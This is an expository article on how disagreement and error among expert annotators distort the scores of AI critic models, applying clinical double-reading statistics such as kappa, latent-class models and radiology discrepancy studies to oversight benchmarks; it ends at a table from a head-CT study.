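# How reliable are expert error annotations used to score AI critics?

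## AI critics, expert error annotations and measures of agreement

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and reports the flaws it finds. The work, often written by another AI system, might be a computer program, a mathematical solution, a medical answer or a plan for an experiment. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a code critic called CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer under review.

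Researchers measure how good a critic is by comparing its comments with flaws that human experts have marked in the same material. Each expert mark is an *error annotation*, a record that an item contains a flaw, usually with its location and an explanation. *Reference labels* are the annotations that researchers treat as the truth when they score the critic, and an *oversight benchmark* is a test set built for this scoring. The method assumes that the experts are right, or at least that other experts would have marked the same things. This matters because a critic loses points for finding a real flaw that the experts overlooked.

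### Why overseers want critics

Developers train many AI models on human ratings. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while the raters notice mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) argued that ChatGPT's mistakes were getting subtler as the model improved, so raters had more trouble spotting them.

The volume of code to check is also a problem. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic code reviewer built at OpenAI that by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. When it left a comment, the code's author revised the code 52.7% of the time. They also argue that checking code can take less work than writing it, because producing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing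 that one is wrong may take only a few well-chosen tests.

AI critics make mistakes too. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They got many pairs wrong, and the order of presentation affected their choices. Critics also report problems that do not exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Anyone relying on a critic needs to know how often it makes each kind of mistake.

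### How a critic gets its score

*Sensitivity*, also called *recall*, is the share of truly flawed items that the critic flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that it leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of its flags that land on something the reference labels call flawed. A critic that comments on everything will have excellent recall and poor precision. Trębacz and colleagues write the trade-off as an expected value, and they want comments that make this as large as possible:

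$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

They gave up some recall to get higher precision, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool.

A critic's written comments are harder to score than yes-or-no answers because two people rarely describe a flaw in the same words. Researchers usually handle this by matching the critic's comments to the reference annotations. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a language model to pair entries in the critic's list with entries in the reference list for the same summary. Each pair counted as a hit, each unmatched comment lowered the critic's precision, and each unmatched reference entry lowered its recall. Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, *F1*.

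When an AI critic's comment matches no annotated error, it may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody annotated. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports only recall for this reason. The researchers had a language model plant errors in papers, and when a reviewer model objected to an unaltered passage, they could not tell without asking experts whether it had invented the problem or found a mistake that was already there. The planted errors also needed human checking, and a manual audit of a sample found that 82.5% were valid. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem with unmatched comments. They tested their reviewer on bugs that people had already found, so they could not say whether its additional findings were right.

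### Whether, where and why

People who build a benchmark can put three different questions to a critic. Is the item flawed? Where is the flaw? Does the critic's explanation match the expert's? Experts can part ways on any of them, as an invented case shows. A woman of 80, who weighs 41 kg and drinks heavily, asks an AI system about her back pain. It replies in four sentences:

1. Paracetamol is a reasonable first choice.
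2. The adult dose does not depend on body weight.
3. Take 1 gram every six hours, four times a day.
4. See a doctor if the pain lasts longer than two weeks.

Suppose that sentence 3 of an answer gives the standard adult dose, which is too high for the patient. One expert flags the answer, but another recognises the dose as standard and passes it. This is an *existence disagreement*, in which experts disagree about whether there is a flaw.

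Now suppose both experts object to the answer, but one marks the dangerous instruction in sentence 3 and the other marks the false premise in sentence 2 that led to it. This is a *location disagreement*. Both choices are defensible, and which one counts as correct depends on whether the benchmark gives credit only for the first wrong step or for the harmful statement.

Both experts might also mark sentence 3 but give different reasons. One writes that the dose is too high for someone so light, and the other that it is too high for a heavy drinker. A critic that mentions only her weight matches the first explanation but not the second, even though it flagged the right sentence and the right number.

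Benchmarks differ in how much they record about errors and critiques. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model-written text, annotators highlighted the offending words, named the type of error, explained it and rated its severity. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) scores a critic's verdict on a solution separately from whether the critic named the same error as the expert. *MMPCBench* (2026) also scores the explanation separately: 2 if the critic pinpoints the root cause given in the reference, 1 if its diagnosis is relevant but misses that cause, and 0 if it is unrelated. The average covers only the items where the critic noticed something wrong, so a critic could do well on it while missing most of the flaws.

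Agreement tends to fall as the question gets more specific. *How2Everything* (2026) had three crowd workers, chosen by a qualification test, look for critical failures in 200 sets of model-written instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.593 on whether a set contained any critical failure and 0.307 on where the first failure was, and the researchers decided to score only the yes-or-no question. Some of that drop was inevitable, because people who disagree about whether there is a failure cannot agree on where it is. The workers were not experts and the tasks needed no special knowledge, so these figures only hint at how well experts would agree.

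*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result for marked passages. Two groups annotated errors in the same texts, one making 176 annotations and the other 154. When one group's annotations were scored against the other's, F1 was 0.34 if any overlap between passages counted as a match, and 0.20 if the groups also had to name the same type of error.

### Why clinical data are useful

Few AI benchmarks come with a careful study of how far their experts agree. Medical researchers have studied agreement among experts since the 1940s. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) traces the idea of observer variation in radiology to mass chest X-ray screening for tuberculosis. Researchers comparing four kinds of image for this screening found that the readers differed from one another more than the image types did. They recommended that at least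 two people read every film independently.

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that almost everything a radiologist or histopathologist does remains available for someone else to re-read later, which is much less true of other specialties. An AI-written answer also stays unchanged, so a second expert can judge exactly what the first one judged.

In the clinical literature, *double reading* means that two clinicians interpret the same scan or specimen, with or without knowledge of each other's conclusions. That knowledge matters a great deal when measuring agreement, because a second reader who has seen the first report may simply go along with it. A *blinded reading* is one made without seeing anyone else's conclusion. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, a medical student acted as controller, removing the original report from each scan and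 excluding scans that the two specialist readers had already helped reinterpret. The specialists then read in separate sessions.

A *second opinion* is a fresh interpretation, often by a specialist, of a case already reported elsewhere. Pathologists also seek them, and according to *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, the American Society for Clinical Pathology advises its members to consider one for critical cases and for types of case that tend to cause problems. Second opinions therefore often concern difficult cases, and disagreement among them may not resemble disagreement over routine work.

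*Discrepancy* is a neutral word for a difference between two readings, whichever of them is right. Brady prefers it to "error" in many cases because "error" implies that the correct reading was indisputable, and radiology often leaves room for honest dispute. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* makes much the same distinction, reserving "error" for a lapse that no expert in the field would defend. A difference between two annotators of an AI answer is likewise a discrepancy until somebody shows which of them was wrong.

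The study designs and arithmetic used to measure disagreement among radiologists also apply to programmers and lawyers. The disagreement rates themselves cannot simply be carried over, because searching a scan for a small shadow is a different skill from checking an argument.

### Measuring agreement on 1,000 sentences

Suppose two experts, A and B, each read the same 1,000 sentences of AI-written text and flag the ones they think are flawed.

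| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A flags** | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| **A passes** | 70 | 730 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of sentences on which the experts gave the same verdict. They both flagged 130 sentences and both passed 730, so they agreed on 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

*Positive agreement* leaves out the sentences that both experts passed. It is twice the number that both flagged, divided by the sum of the two experts' flags:

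$$\frac{2 \times 130}{200 + 200} = 65\%$$

If expert A has flagged a sentence, there is a 65% chance that expert B flagged it too. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that positive agreement is the same quantity as F1, so an expert scored as a critic, using a colleague's flags as the reference labels, would get 65%.

A stricter measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of sentences both experts flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Here that is 130 out of 270, or 48%. Vanbelle and colleagues report a rule of thumb that at 0.5 or below, once one observer has called a case positive, the other does no better than a fair coin. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because someone tossing a coin would also flag about 400 of the 800 sentences that A did not flag, and B flagged only 70 of them.

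*Kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. Imagine that A and B each flagged 20% of the sentences without reading them. They would both flag 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% of the sentences while knowing nothing about them. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond that level, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.18}{0.32} \approx 0.56$$

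A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here the experts disagreed on 14% of sentences, compared with the 32% expected by chance, so they disagreed a little under half as often as chance would predict.

### Why raw agreement looks high when flaws are rare

Raw agreement is an average of the agreement on flags and the agreement on passes, weighted by how often the experts use each verdict, so agreement on flags counts for less when flaws are rarer. In the table, the experts agree on 65% of their flags and about 91% of their passes. Only a fifth of their verdicts are flags, so raw agreement is 86%.

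In a more extreme example, each expert again flags 70 sentences that the other passes, but they both flag only 10 and both pass 850. Raw agreement is still 86%, but positive agreement falls to 12.5% and kappa to about 0.05, because the two experts agree on almost none of the sentences that either considers flawed.

Real readers can also have high agreement but a much lower kappa. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, radiologists read films of 278 young children who lived with tuberculosis patients. Their agreement was 91.3%, but kappa was 0.51. The final reading was normal for 91.7% of the children, so a reader who called every film normal would have matched it slightly more often than the radiologists matched each other.

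Kappa varies with the mix of cases. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using eye examinations of 60 dogs. Two examiners judged whether each dog was fit to breed, and they agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%). Nearly all the dogs were fit, and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between fit and unfit, with the 7 disagreements unchanged. Kappa rose to 0.77. They warn against comparing kappas from studies with different proportions of positive cases, and call the cut-offs behind labels such as "slight" or "good" agreement somewhat arbitrary.

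Unlike raw agreement and kappa, positive agreement does not change when the table gains sentences that neither expert flagged. Adding 9,000 such sentences to the original table raises raw agreement to 98.6% and kappa to 0.64, but leaves positive agreement at 65%. The experts' judgments of the original sentences are the same throughout. However, positive agreement does not correct for chance. Two people who each flagged 20% of the sentences at random would still score about 20%, and two who each flagged half at random would score about 50%.

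None of these figures alone fully describes how two experts compare. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters and a senior colleague each made 1,170 decisions about whether a given reason for using a catheter applied to a given patient. The second rater matched the senior more often than the first did (94.0% of decisions against 91.2%) and had a higher kappa (0.71 against 0.63). Yet the second rater accepted only 75% of the reasons the senior accepted, while the first accepted 82%. The second rater's overall agreement was still higher because that rater accepted fewer reasons that the senior rejected.

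## How annotation errors change a critic's measured score

The table of 1,000 sentences records which ones experts A and B flagged, but not which were really flawed. Suppose 200 (20%) were flawed, and each expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Expert A then flags 160 of the 200 flawed sentences and 40 of the 800 sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A flags** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
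| **A passes** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Expert B makes as many mistakes as A. If their mistakes are also independent, B is no more likely to miss a flaw that A missed than one that A caught. B then catches 80% of the 160 flaws that A caught, which is 128, and wrongly flags 5% of the 40 sound sentences that A wrongly flagged, which is 2. Both experts therefore flag 130 sentences, the same number as in the earlier table. The same calculation gives the table's other cells.

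### What a perfect critic would score

A perfect critic would flag the 200 flawed sentences and nothing else. If researchers who don't know which sentences are flawed scored it against expert A's flags, 160 of its 200 flags would match. The other 40 are real flaws that A overlooked, but they would count as false alarms. A's own 40 false alarms would count as flaws that the critic missed. The critic would therefore get 0.80 for recall, precision and F1. This is the *score ceiling*, the score that a perfect critic would get against imperfect reference labels.

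Expert B, scored the same way, gets only 0.65. B loses points for both experts' mistakes, while the perfect critic loses points only for A's. A critic can therefore score higher than the agreement between experts, which people often treat as the ceiling. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue against the same assumption. In this example, a critic with an F1 of 0.72 scores higher than expert B and still has room to improve.

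### The general formulas

The same reasoning works for any critic. Let $p$ be the share of sentences that are flawed, $s_A$ and $c_A$ the annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and $s_C$ and $c_C$ the critic's. The critic and the annotator can both flag a sentence for two reasons: it is flawed and both catch it, or it is sound and both raise a false alarm. If their mistakes are independent, the share of sentences that both flag is

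$$M = p\,s_A s_C + (1-p)(1-c_A)(1-c_C)$$

The annotator flags a share $L$ of all sentences, and the critic flags a share $F$:

$$L = p\,s_A + (1-p)(1-c_A) \qquad F = p\,s_C + (1-p)(1-c_C)$$

The scores that researchers see are then

$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{M}{L} \qquad \text{measured precision} = \frac{M}{F}$$

A critic that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences would flag 260 sentences, of which 180 are flawed, so its true recall would be 0.90 and its true precision 0.69. Only 148 of its flags would match A's, so its measured recall would be 0.74 and its measured precision 0.57.

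The formulas are much simpler for a perfect critic. Its measured precision equals the annotator's sensitivity, because its only unmatched flags are on flaws the annotator missed. Its measured recall equals the annotator's own precision, the share of the annotator's flags that were right. That share depends heavily on how common flaws are, and it can be very low when flaws are rare, even if the annotator is right about 95% of sound sentences. If only 20 of the 1,000 sentences were flawed, an expert as accurate as A would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 sound ones. The perfect critic's measured precision would still be 0.80, but its measured recall would drop to 16 out of 65, or 0.25.

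Medical statisticians have already worked this out for diagnostic tests. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, gave the example of computer diagnosis, which appears to make more errors than it does when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives apparent sensitivity and specificity on the same assumption of independent mistakes, and describes it as reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms. The assumption is probably reasonable for a blood test and an X-ray, but much less clearly so for an expert and an AI critic, since both read the same words and look for the same kinds of flaw.

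If researchers knew the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, they could invert the formulas to calculate the critic's true accuracy from its measured score, but they usually know only how often the annotators agree.

### Why agreement cannot tell false alarms from missed flaws

The table of 1,000 sentences does not determine how accurate the experts are. It also fits experts who never raise a false alarm but catch only 65% of flaws, provided that about 308 sentences are flawed. Each expert then flags 200 sentences (65% of 308), and they both flag 130 (65% of 200). At the other extreme, the table fits experts who never miss a flaw but wrongly flag about 9% of sound sentences, provided that only about 123 are flawed. The perfect critic gets a different score in each case:

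| Share flawed | Experts' sensitivity | Experts' specificity | Perfect critic's recall | Perfect critic's precision | Perfect critic's F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 31% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

More sentences would not help, because the three rows predict the same table at any sample size. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain it by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent observations. There are five unknowns, two error rates for each of two observers plus the share of positive cases, but a two-by-two table with a fixed total supplies only three independent numbers.

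F1 varies much less than recall and precision. If the two experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the perfect critic's F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.80 for every combination that fits the table. Agreement data can therefore give a rough estimate of the ceiling on F1, but they are of very little use for working out how much of the shortfall is in recall and how much is in precision.

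This matters most for the flags that match nothing in the reference labels. The critic above flagged 260 sentences, and 112 of those flags were unmatched. If 20% of the sentences are flawed and the experts have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, then 36 of the 112 are real flaws and 76 are false alarms. If the experts instead catch 65% of flaws and never raise false alarms, the critic would get the same score against A by catching 74% of flaws and raising fewer false alarms. About 80 of the 112 unmatched flags would then be real flaws and 32 would be false alarms. Someone deciding whether this critic is too noisy to use would want to know which case is true, but neither the experts' agreement nor the critic's score against A shows that.

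The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they compare a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard. It also asks for the full two-by-two table. The arithmetic is the same, but the FDA recommends the different terms because two tests can agree and both be wrong, and because a disagreement does not show that the new test is the wrong one. By this convention, a critic's "recall" against a single expert's flags would count as a measure of agreement.

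### When the critic makes the same mistakes as the experts

The calculations so far assume that the critic's mistakes are independent of the annotators', in which case label errors usually make a good critic look worse than it is. But a critic that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can get an inflated score, and can even score above a more accurate critic.

Suppose again that 200 sentences are flawed and that A catches 160 of them. One critic finds 180 flaws, and its mistakes are independent of A's. A second critic finds only 150, all among the 160 that A caught, because it tends to overlook whatever A overlooks. Each critic also flags 40 sound sentences, and A flagged 2 of those 40 too.

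| | Independent critic | Critic with A's blind spots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real flaws found, out of 200 | 180 | 150 |
| True recall | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| True precision | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Flags that match A's | 146 | 152 |
| Measured recall | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Measured precision | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Measured F1 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The independent critic has better recall and better precision, yet both of its measured scores are lower, mostly because A missed 36 of the real flaws it found and each of these counts against it. A critic that copied A's flags would get a perfect score, while a critic that made no mistakes would get 0.80. In this example, no critic whose mistakes are independent of A's can get an F1 above 0.80, so a higher score (beyond what luck could explain) would be a sign of shared mistakes rather than exceptional skill.

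*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a constructed example to show how large this effect can be. The reference test catches half of true cases and never raises a false alarm, and the new test catches 80% of true cases. If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results on people with the disease have a correlation of 0.4, the new test's measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

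Imperfect labels do not necessarily change how critics rank. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused fairly little bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. A comparison between two critics with similar training is therefore probably less prone to strong bias, since both may share the experts' errors to a similar degree. The risk is greater if developers trained only one of the critics on annotations from the experts who wrote the reference labels.

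Shared mistakes also limit what a score can show about true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's accuracy against aggregated human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. The bound holds for the perfect critic, which agrees with A on 92% of the 1,000 sentences and is right about all of them. It does not hold for the critic that copies A, which has a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 92%.

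Experts can also share blind spots with one another. Walter and Irwig thought that any correlation between observers' errors would most likely be positive, since clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Observers then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. If A and B made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every sentence and have a kappa of 1, but a perfect critic would still score only 0.80 against either of them. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a perfect critic would score high, unless there is reason to think the experts make different mistakes.

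### Estimating the experts' accuracy without the right answers

Statisticians use *latent-class models* to estimate how accurate several readers are when nobody knows the truth. They treat the true state of each item as a hidden category, or *latent class*, and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of answers.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate readers' error rates without knowing which items are actually flawed. The researcher starts with a provisional guess about each item, for example that a sentence is flawed if most readers flagged it, and uses those guesses to calculate each reader's error rates and the share of items that are flawed. The researcher then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to readers who seem reliable.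 The two steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", and it works for ratings with several categories as well as for yes-or-no judgments.

Three readers giving yes-or-no judgments are enough to estimate both their error rates and the share of flawed items. Each reader has two error rates, so there are seven unknowns in total. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers. Walter and Irwig apply this method to three experienced readers who independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases.

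Taking the majority's verdict as the truth gave lower miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. This is expected because each reader's vote helps decide the majority, and a case that two readers missed no longer counts as a case. The model's estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the 1,692 men had the condition. An oversight benchmark with a lot of text but few flaws in it would have the same problem.

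An AI critic can serve as the third reader. Two explanations fit the score against A of the critic with 112 unmatched flags, but they imply different results on the 130 sentences that both experts flagged. If the experts have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, nearly all of those sentences are flawed, and a critic that catches 90% of flaws should flag about 115 of them. If the experts never raise false alarms and the critic catches 74% of flaws, it should flag about 96. Researchers can check which explanation fits better only if they keep each expert's flags separate instead of publishing one merged set of labels.

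Hui and Walter's method estimates error rates with only two readers. It requires two groups of items with different shares of positive cases but the same error rates. The data then provide six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns (four error rates and two shares).

A second group of sentences with fewer flaws can help separate these two explanations, which the first table alone could not. Suppose A and B read 1,000 such sentences and each flags 125. If they never raise false alarms and catch 65% of flaws, they would both flag 81 of the same sentences, so their positive agreement would still be 65%. If they have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, they would both flag only 66, and their positive agreement would fall to 53%, because a larger share of their flags would now be false alarms, which rarely coincide.

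Hui and Walter tested the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They combined results from 555 people in a school district, where the disease was rare, and 1,322 people at a sanatorium, where it was common. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. A separate study gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture and found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. This is good evidence that the method can work, though the circumstances were favourable because both tests were very accurate and the two groups were very different.

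AI researchers could try the same method with answers from a weaker and a stronger model, since the stronger one should make fewer errors. But the method assumes that the experts' error rates are the same for both models' answers, which looks doubtful. If a stronger model's mistakes are also subtler, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT, the experts will catch a smaller share of them, and the method will give wrong estimates. Researchers also have to assume that the experts do better than chance, because every solution has a counterpart that fits the data equally well, in which flawed and sound answers are swapped and the experts are wrong more often than right.

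### What happens when the independence assumption fails

The standard versions of these methods assume that different readers' answers are independent, given whether the item is flawed. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases. It is less plausible for people reading text. Readers tend to catch the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, which is enough to make their mistakes correlate.

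When two readers share errors, a third can look less accurate than they are. In the X-ray example, one reader came out worse than the other two on both kinds of error. Walter and Irwig note that this reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but that the same numbers could arise if the other two shared errors. A good AI critic working beside two experts who trained together could look like the worst of the three because the experts make the same mistakes.

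With the correlations added, the model again has more unknowns than the data can determine. Three readers form three pairs, and each pair needs one correlation for flawed items and one for sound items. That raises the number of unknowns from 7 to 13, while the data still supply 7 numbers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* addresses this problem in a model of colorectal cancer testing, where a patient takes the same test twice and also has a reference result. It assumes that the repeated test has the same error rates both times, that its errors are independent of the reference's, and that the reference never wrongly records a cancer. Each assumption has a medical justification, but an equivalent for AI benchmarks, such as assuming that experts never raise false alarms, would be much harder to defend.

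With four readers, the data provide six more numbers than the basic model needs, and researchers can use the extra numbers to test whether the readers' mistakes look independent. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may have little power to detect dependence, and that the model can fit poorly for other reasons.

Simulations give mixed results for these methods when errors are correlated. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but that they were still much better than those from treating an imperfect test as the truth. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several ways of correcting a test's measured accuracy, and all of them did poorly when the test's errors correlated with the reference's. A latent-class estimate is therefore probably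 worth reporting next to a critic's raw score, but not as a replacement for better evidence about which flags were right. No calculation on the readers' flags can reveal which flaws every reader missed, so finding those flaws takes outside information, such as a program that fails when someone runs it.

### When experts can reasonably disagree

The examples so far treat every sentence as either flawed or sound, but some sentences are not clearly either. In the answer about back pain, one physician might accept the advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts longer than two weeks, while another might find it too relaxed for a woman of 80. Both may be competent and attentive, and reading the sentence more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

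*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between *annotation uncertainty*, which comes from mistakes, bias or poor tools, and *inherent uncertainty*, which remains because the available information does not settle the question. More annotators or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty, but generally not inherent uncertainty. It is hard to tell from annotators' disagreement alone which kind caused it.

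Stutz and colleagues studied AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 419 possibilities. Dermatologists had each ranked the likely conditions for each case. Earlier researchers combined these rankings into a single answer and scored the AI against it. Stutz and colleagues instead calculated a range of answers that the same rankings could support, and averaged the AI's score over that range. The top answer was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. In one difficult case, the leading candidates were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and small changes in how the researchers weighed the dermatologists' opinions could change which came first. A system's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible answers they used.

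Scoring against the single combined answer typically made the systems look better than the averaged score did. Imperfect labels made the perfect critic, by contrast, look worse, but these systems were far from perfect. Stutz and colleagues had also trained them on lists combined by the same formula, which may have helped them match its answers. The averaged score is not the true accuracy either, because it depends on how much the researchers choose to trust the dermatologists, a choice the data don't settle.

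*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose experts split evenly on whether each sentence in a set contains an error, and a benchmark keeps one expert's verdict on each. A careful critic and a random one will then each match about half of the labels. If a benchmark contains many such sentences, the gap between the scores of good and bad critics shrinks.

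The way researchers ask the question can make this worse. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies AI judges, which rate the output of other AI systems and which researchers usually check against human ratings. Raters normally have to choose one answer even if they think two are reasonable, and people and models may choose differently in these cases. A physician who finds the two-week advice borderline might pass it, while a model that also rates it borderline flags it. The benchmark then records a disagreement even though their assessments barely differ.

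The paper proposes letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the proposed one. In simulations, ordinary rater error affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking did, because the simulated errors affected only the human ratings, while tie-breaking also affected the judges' ratings.

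Researchers who have only single-answer ratings cannot recover which other answers the raters would have accepted, but they can still avoid false precision. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* offers a way to calculate an interval for a model's performance from partial information about which items have more than one acceptable answer. For a critic, that would mean publishing a range of scores, which would be wider when more of the sentences are borderline.

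## Double reading in routine radiology

Estimating a score ceiling requires knowing how often experts disagree, and radiology departments have collected such figures for decades. Some departments routinely have a second radiologist read scans. In a Norwegian survey that Geijer and Geijer cite, radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations, which took an estimated 20–25% of their working hours.

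Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of what a second reading adds, excluding screening programmes and the checking of trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%, and minor ones were much more common. The lowest rate came from a study in which neuroradiologists re-read 1,081 emergency head CT scans and found four clinically significant errors. The highest came from a children's hospital, where specialists re-read 773 examinations of referred patients and had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports. Geijer and Geijer did not calculate an average because the studies defined a significant discrepancy so differently.

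### Why the rates differ so much

A discrepancy rate can change by a factor of ten depending on whether it counts all disagreements or only those that change the patient's care. At one American trauma centre, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the original readings of abdominal and pelvic scans, but care changed in only 2.3% of cases. In a British study, three radiologists independently read emergency X-rays. Geijer and Geijer list its result as major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, but Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, cite the same study as finding that the three readers agreed on 74% of skeletal films, 61% of chest films and only 51% of abdominal films.

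Studies also differ in what they count. In a French study of patients with multiple injuries, the first reading missed 37% of lesions (280 out of 765), while most other studies count patients or scans. The choice of unit matters just as much for text. If two annotators disagree on 2% of sentences, and the disagreements fall at random, they will disagree on at least one sentence in about a third of 20-sentence answers.

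Case mix affects the rate of disagreement because readers have little to disagree about when a scan is normal. In a Norwegian study of abdominal CT, the first reader chose which scans needed a second look, and the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of the reports. When an American department picked 11,222 examinations at random and had groups of radiologists review them, the groups thought 2.7% of the reports should change. The two studies differed in other ways, but some of the gap must come from radiologists sending their hardest cases for a second look.

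The second reader's specialism also affects how many discrepancies are found. In a study of CT scans taken after hours, core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of reports, while colleagues who worked there only part of the time found them in 2.0%. Specialists changed many reports in most of the studies Geijer and Geijer reviewed. However, those studies usually treated the specialist's version as correct, so the number of changes does not show how many were improvements.

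The remaining factor is blinding. When a neuroradiologist re-read 1,000 cases that colleagues at the same institution had already reported, the two readings differed in a clinically significant way in only 2%. Guérin and colleagues remark that anyone who has studied the reliability of imaging may find such low rates unbelievable. They set out to test what would happen if the second reader knew nothing about the first report.

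### Two blinded readings of 119 head scans

The study took place at a Montreal teaching hospital between July 2012 and July 2013. Guérin and colleagues picked a few outpatient head scans at random each week and sent each one back into the next day's work as if it were new. The second radiologist had no access to the first report. The eight neuroradiologists had 1 to 37 years of experience. They knew a study was under way, but its patients were less than 1% of those they saw, so they could not guess which scans were in it.

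One of the researchers then compared the two reports for each of the 119 patients. A *class 1* discrepancy meant both reports mentioned a finding but differed on its location or severity. A *class 2* discrepancy meant one report left out a finding, or they contradicted each other about whether a lesion had changed or come back.

| What the researcher compared | Pairs of reports | Concordant | Class 1 | Class 2 |
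|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinically pertinent findings | 119 | 90 (75.6%) | 11 (9.2%) | 18 (15.1%) |
| Incidental findings | 119 | 78 (65.5%) | 6 (5.0%) | 35 (29.4%) |
| Answer to the referring doctor's question | 98 | 85 (86.7%) | 1 (1.0%) | 12 (12.2%) |

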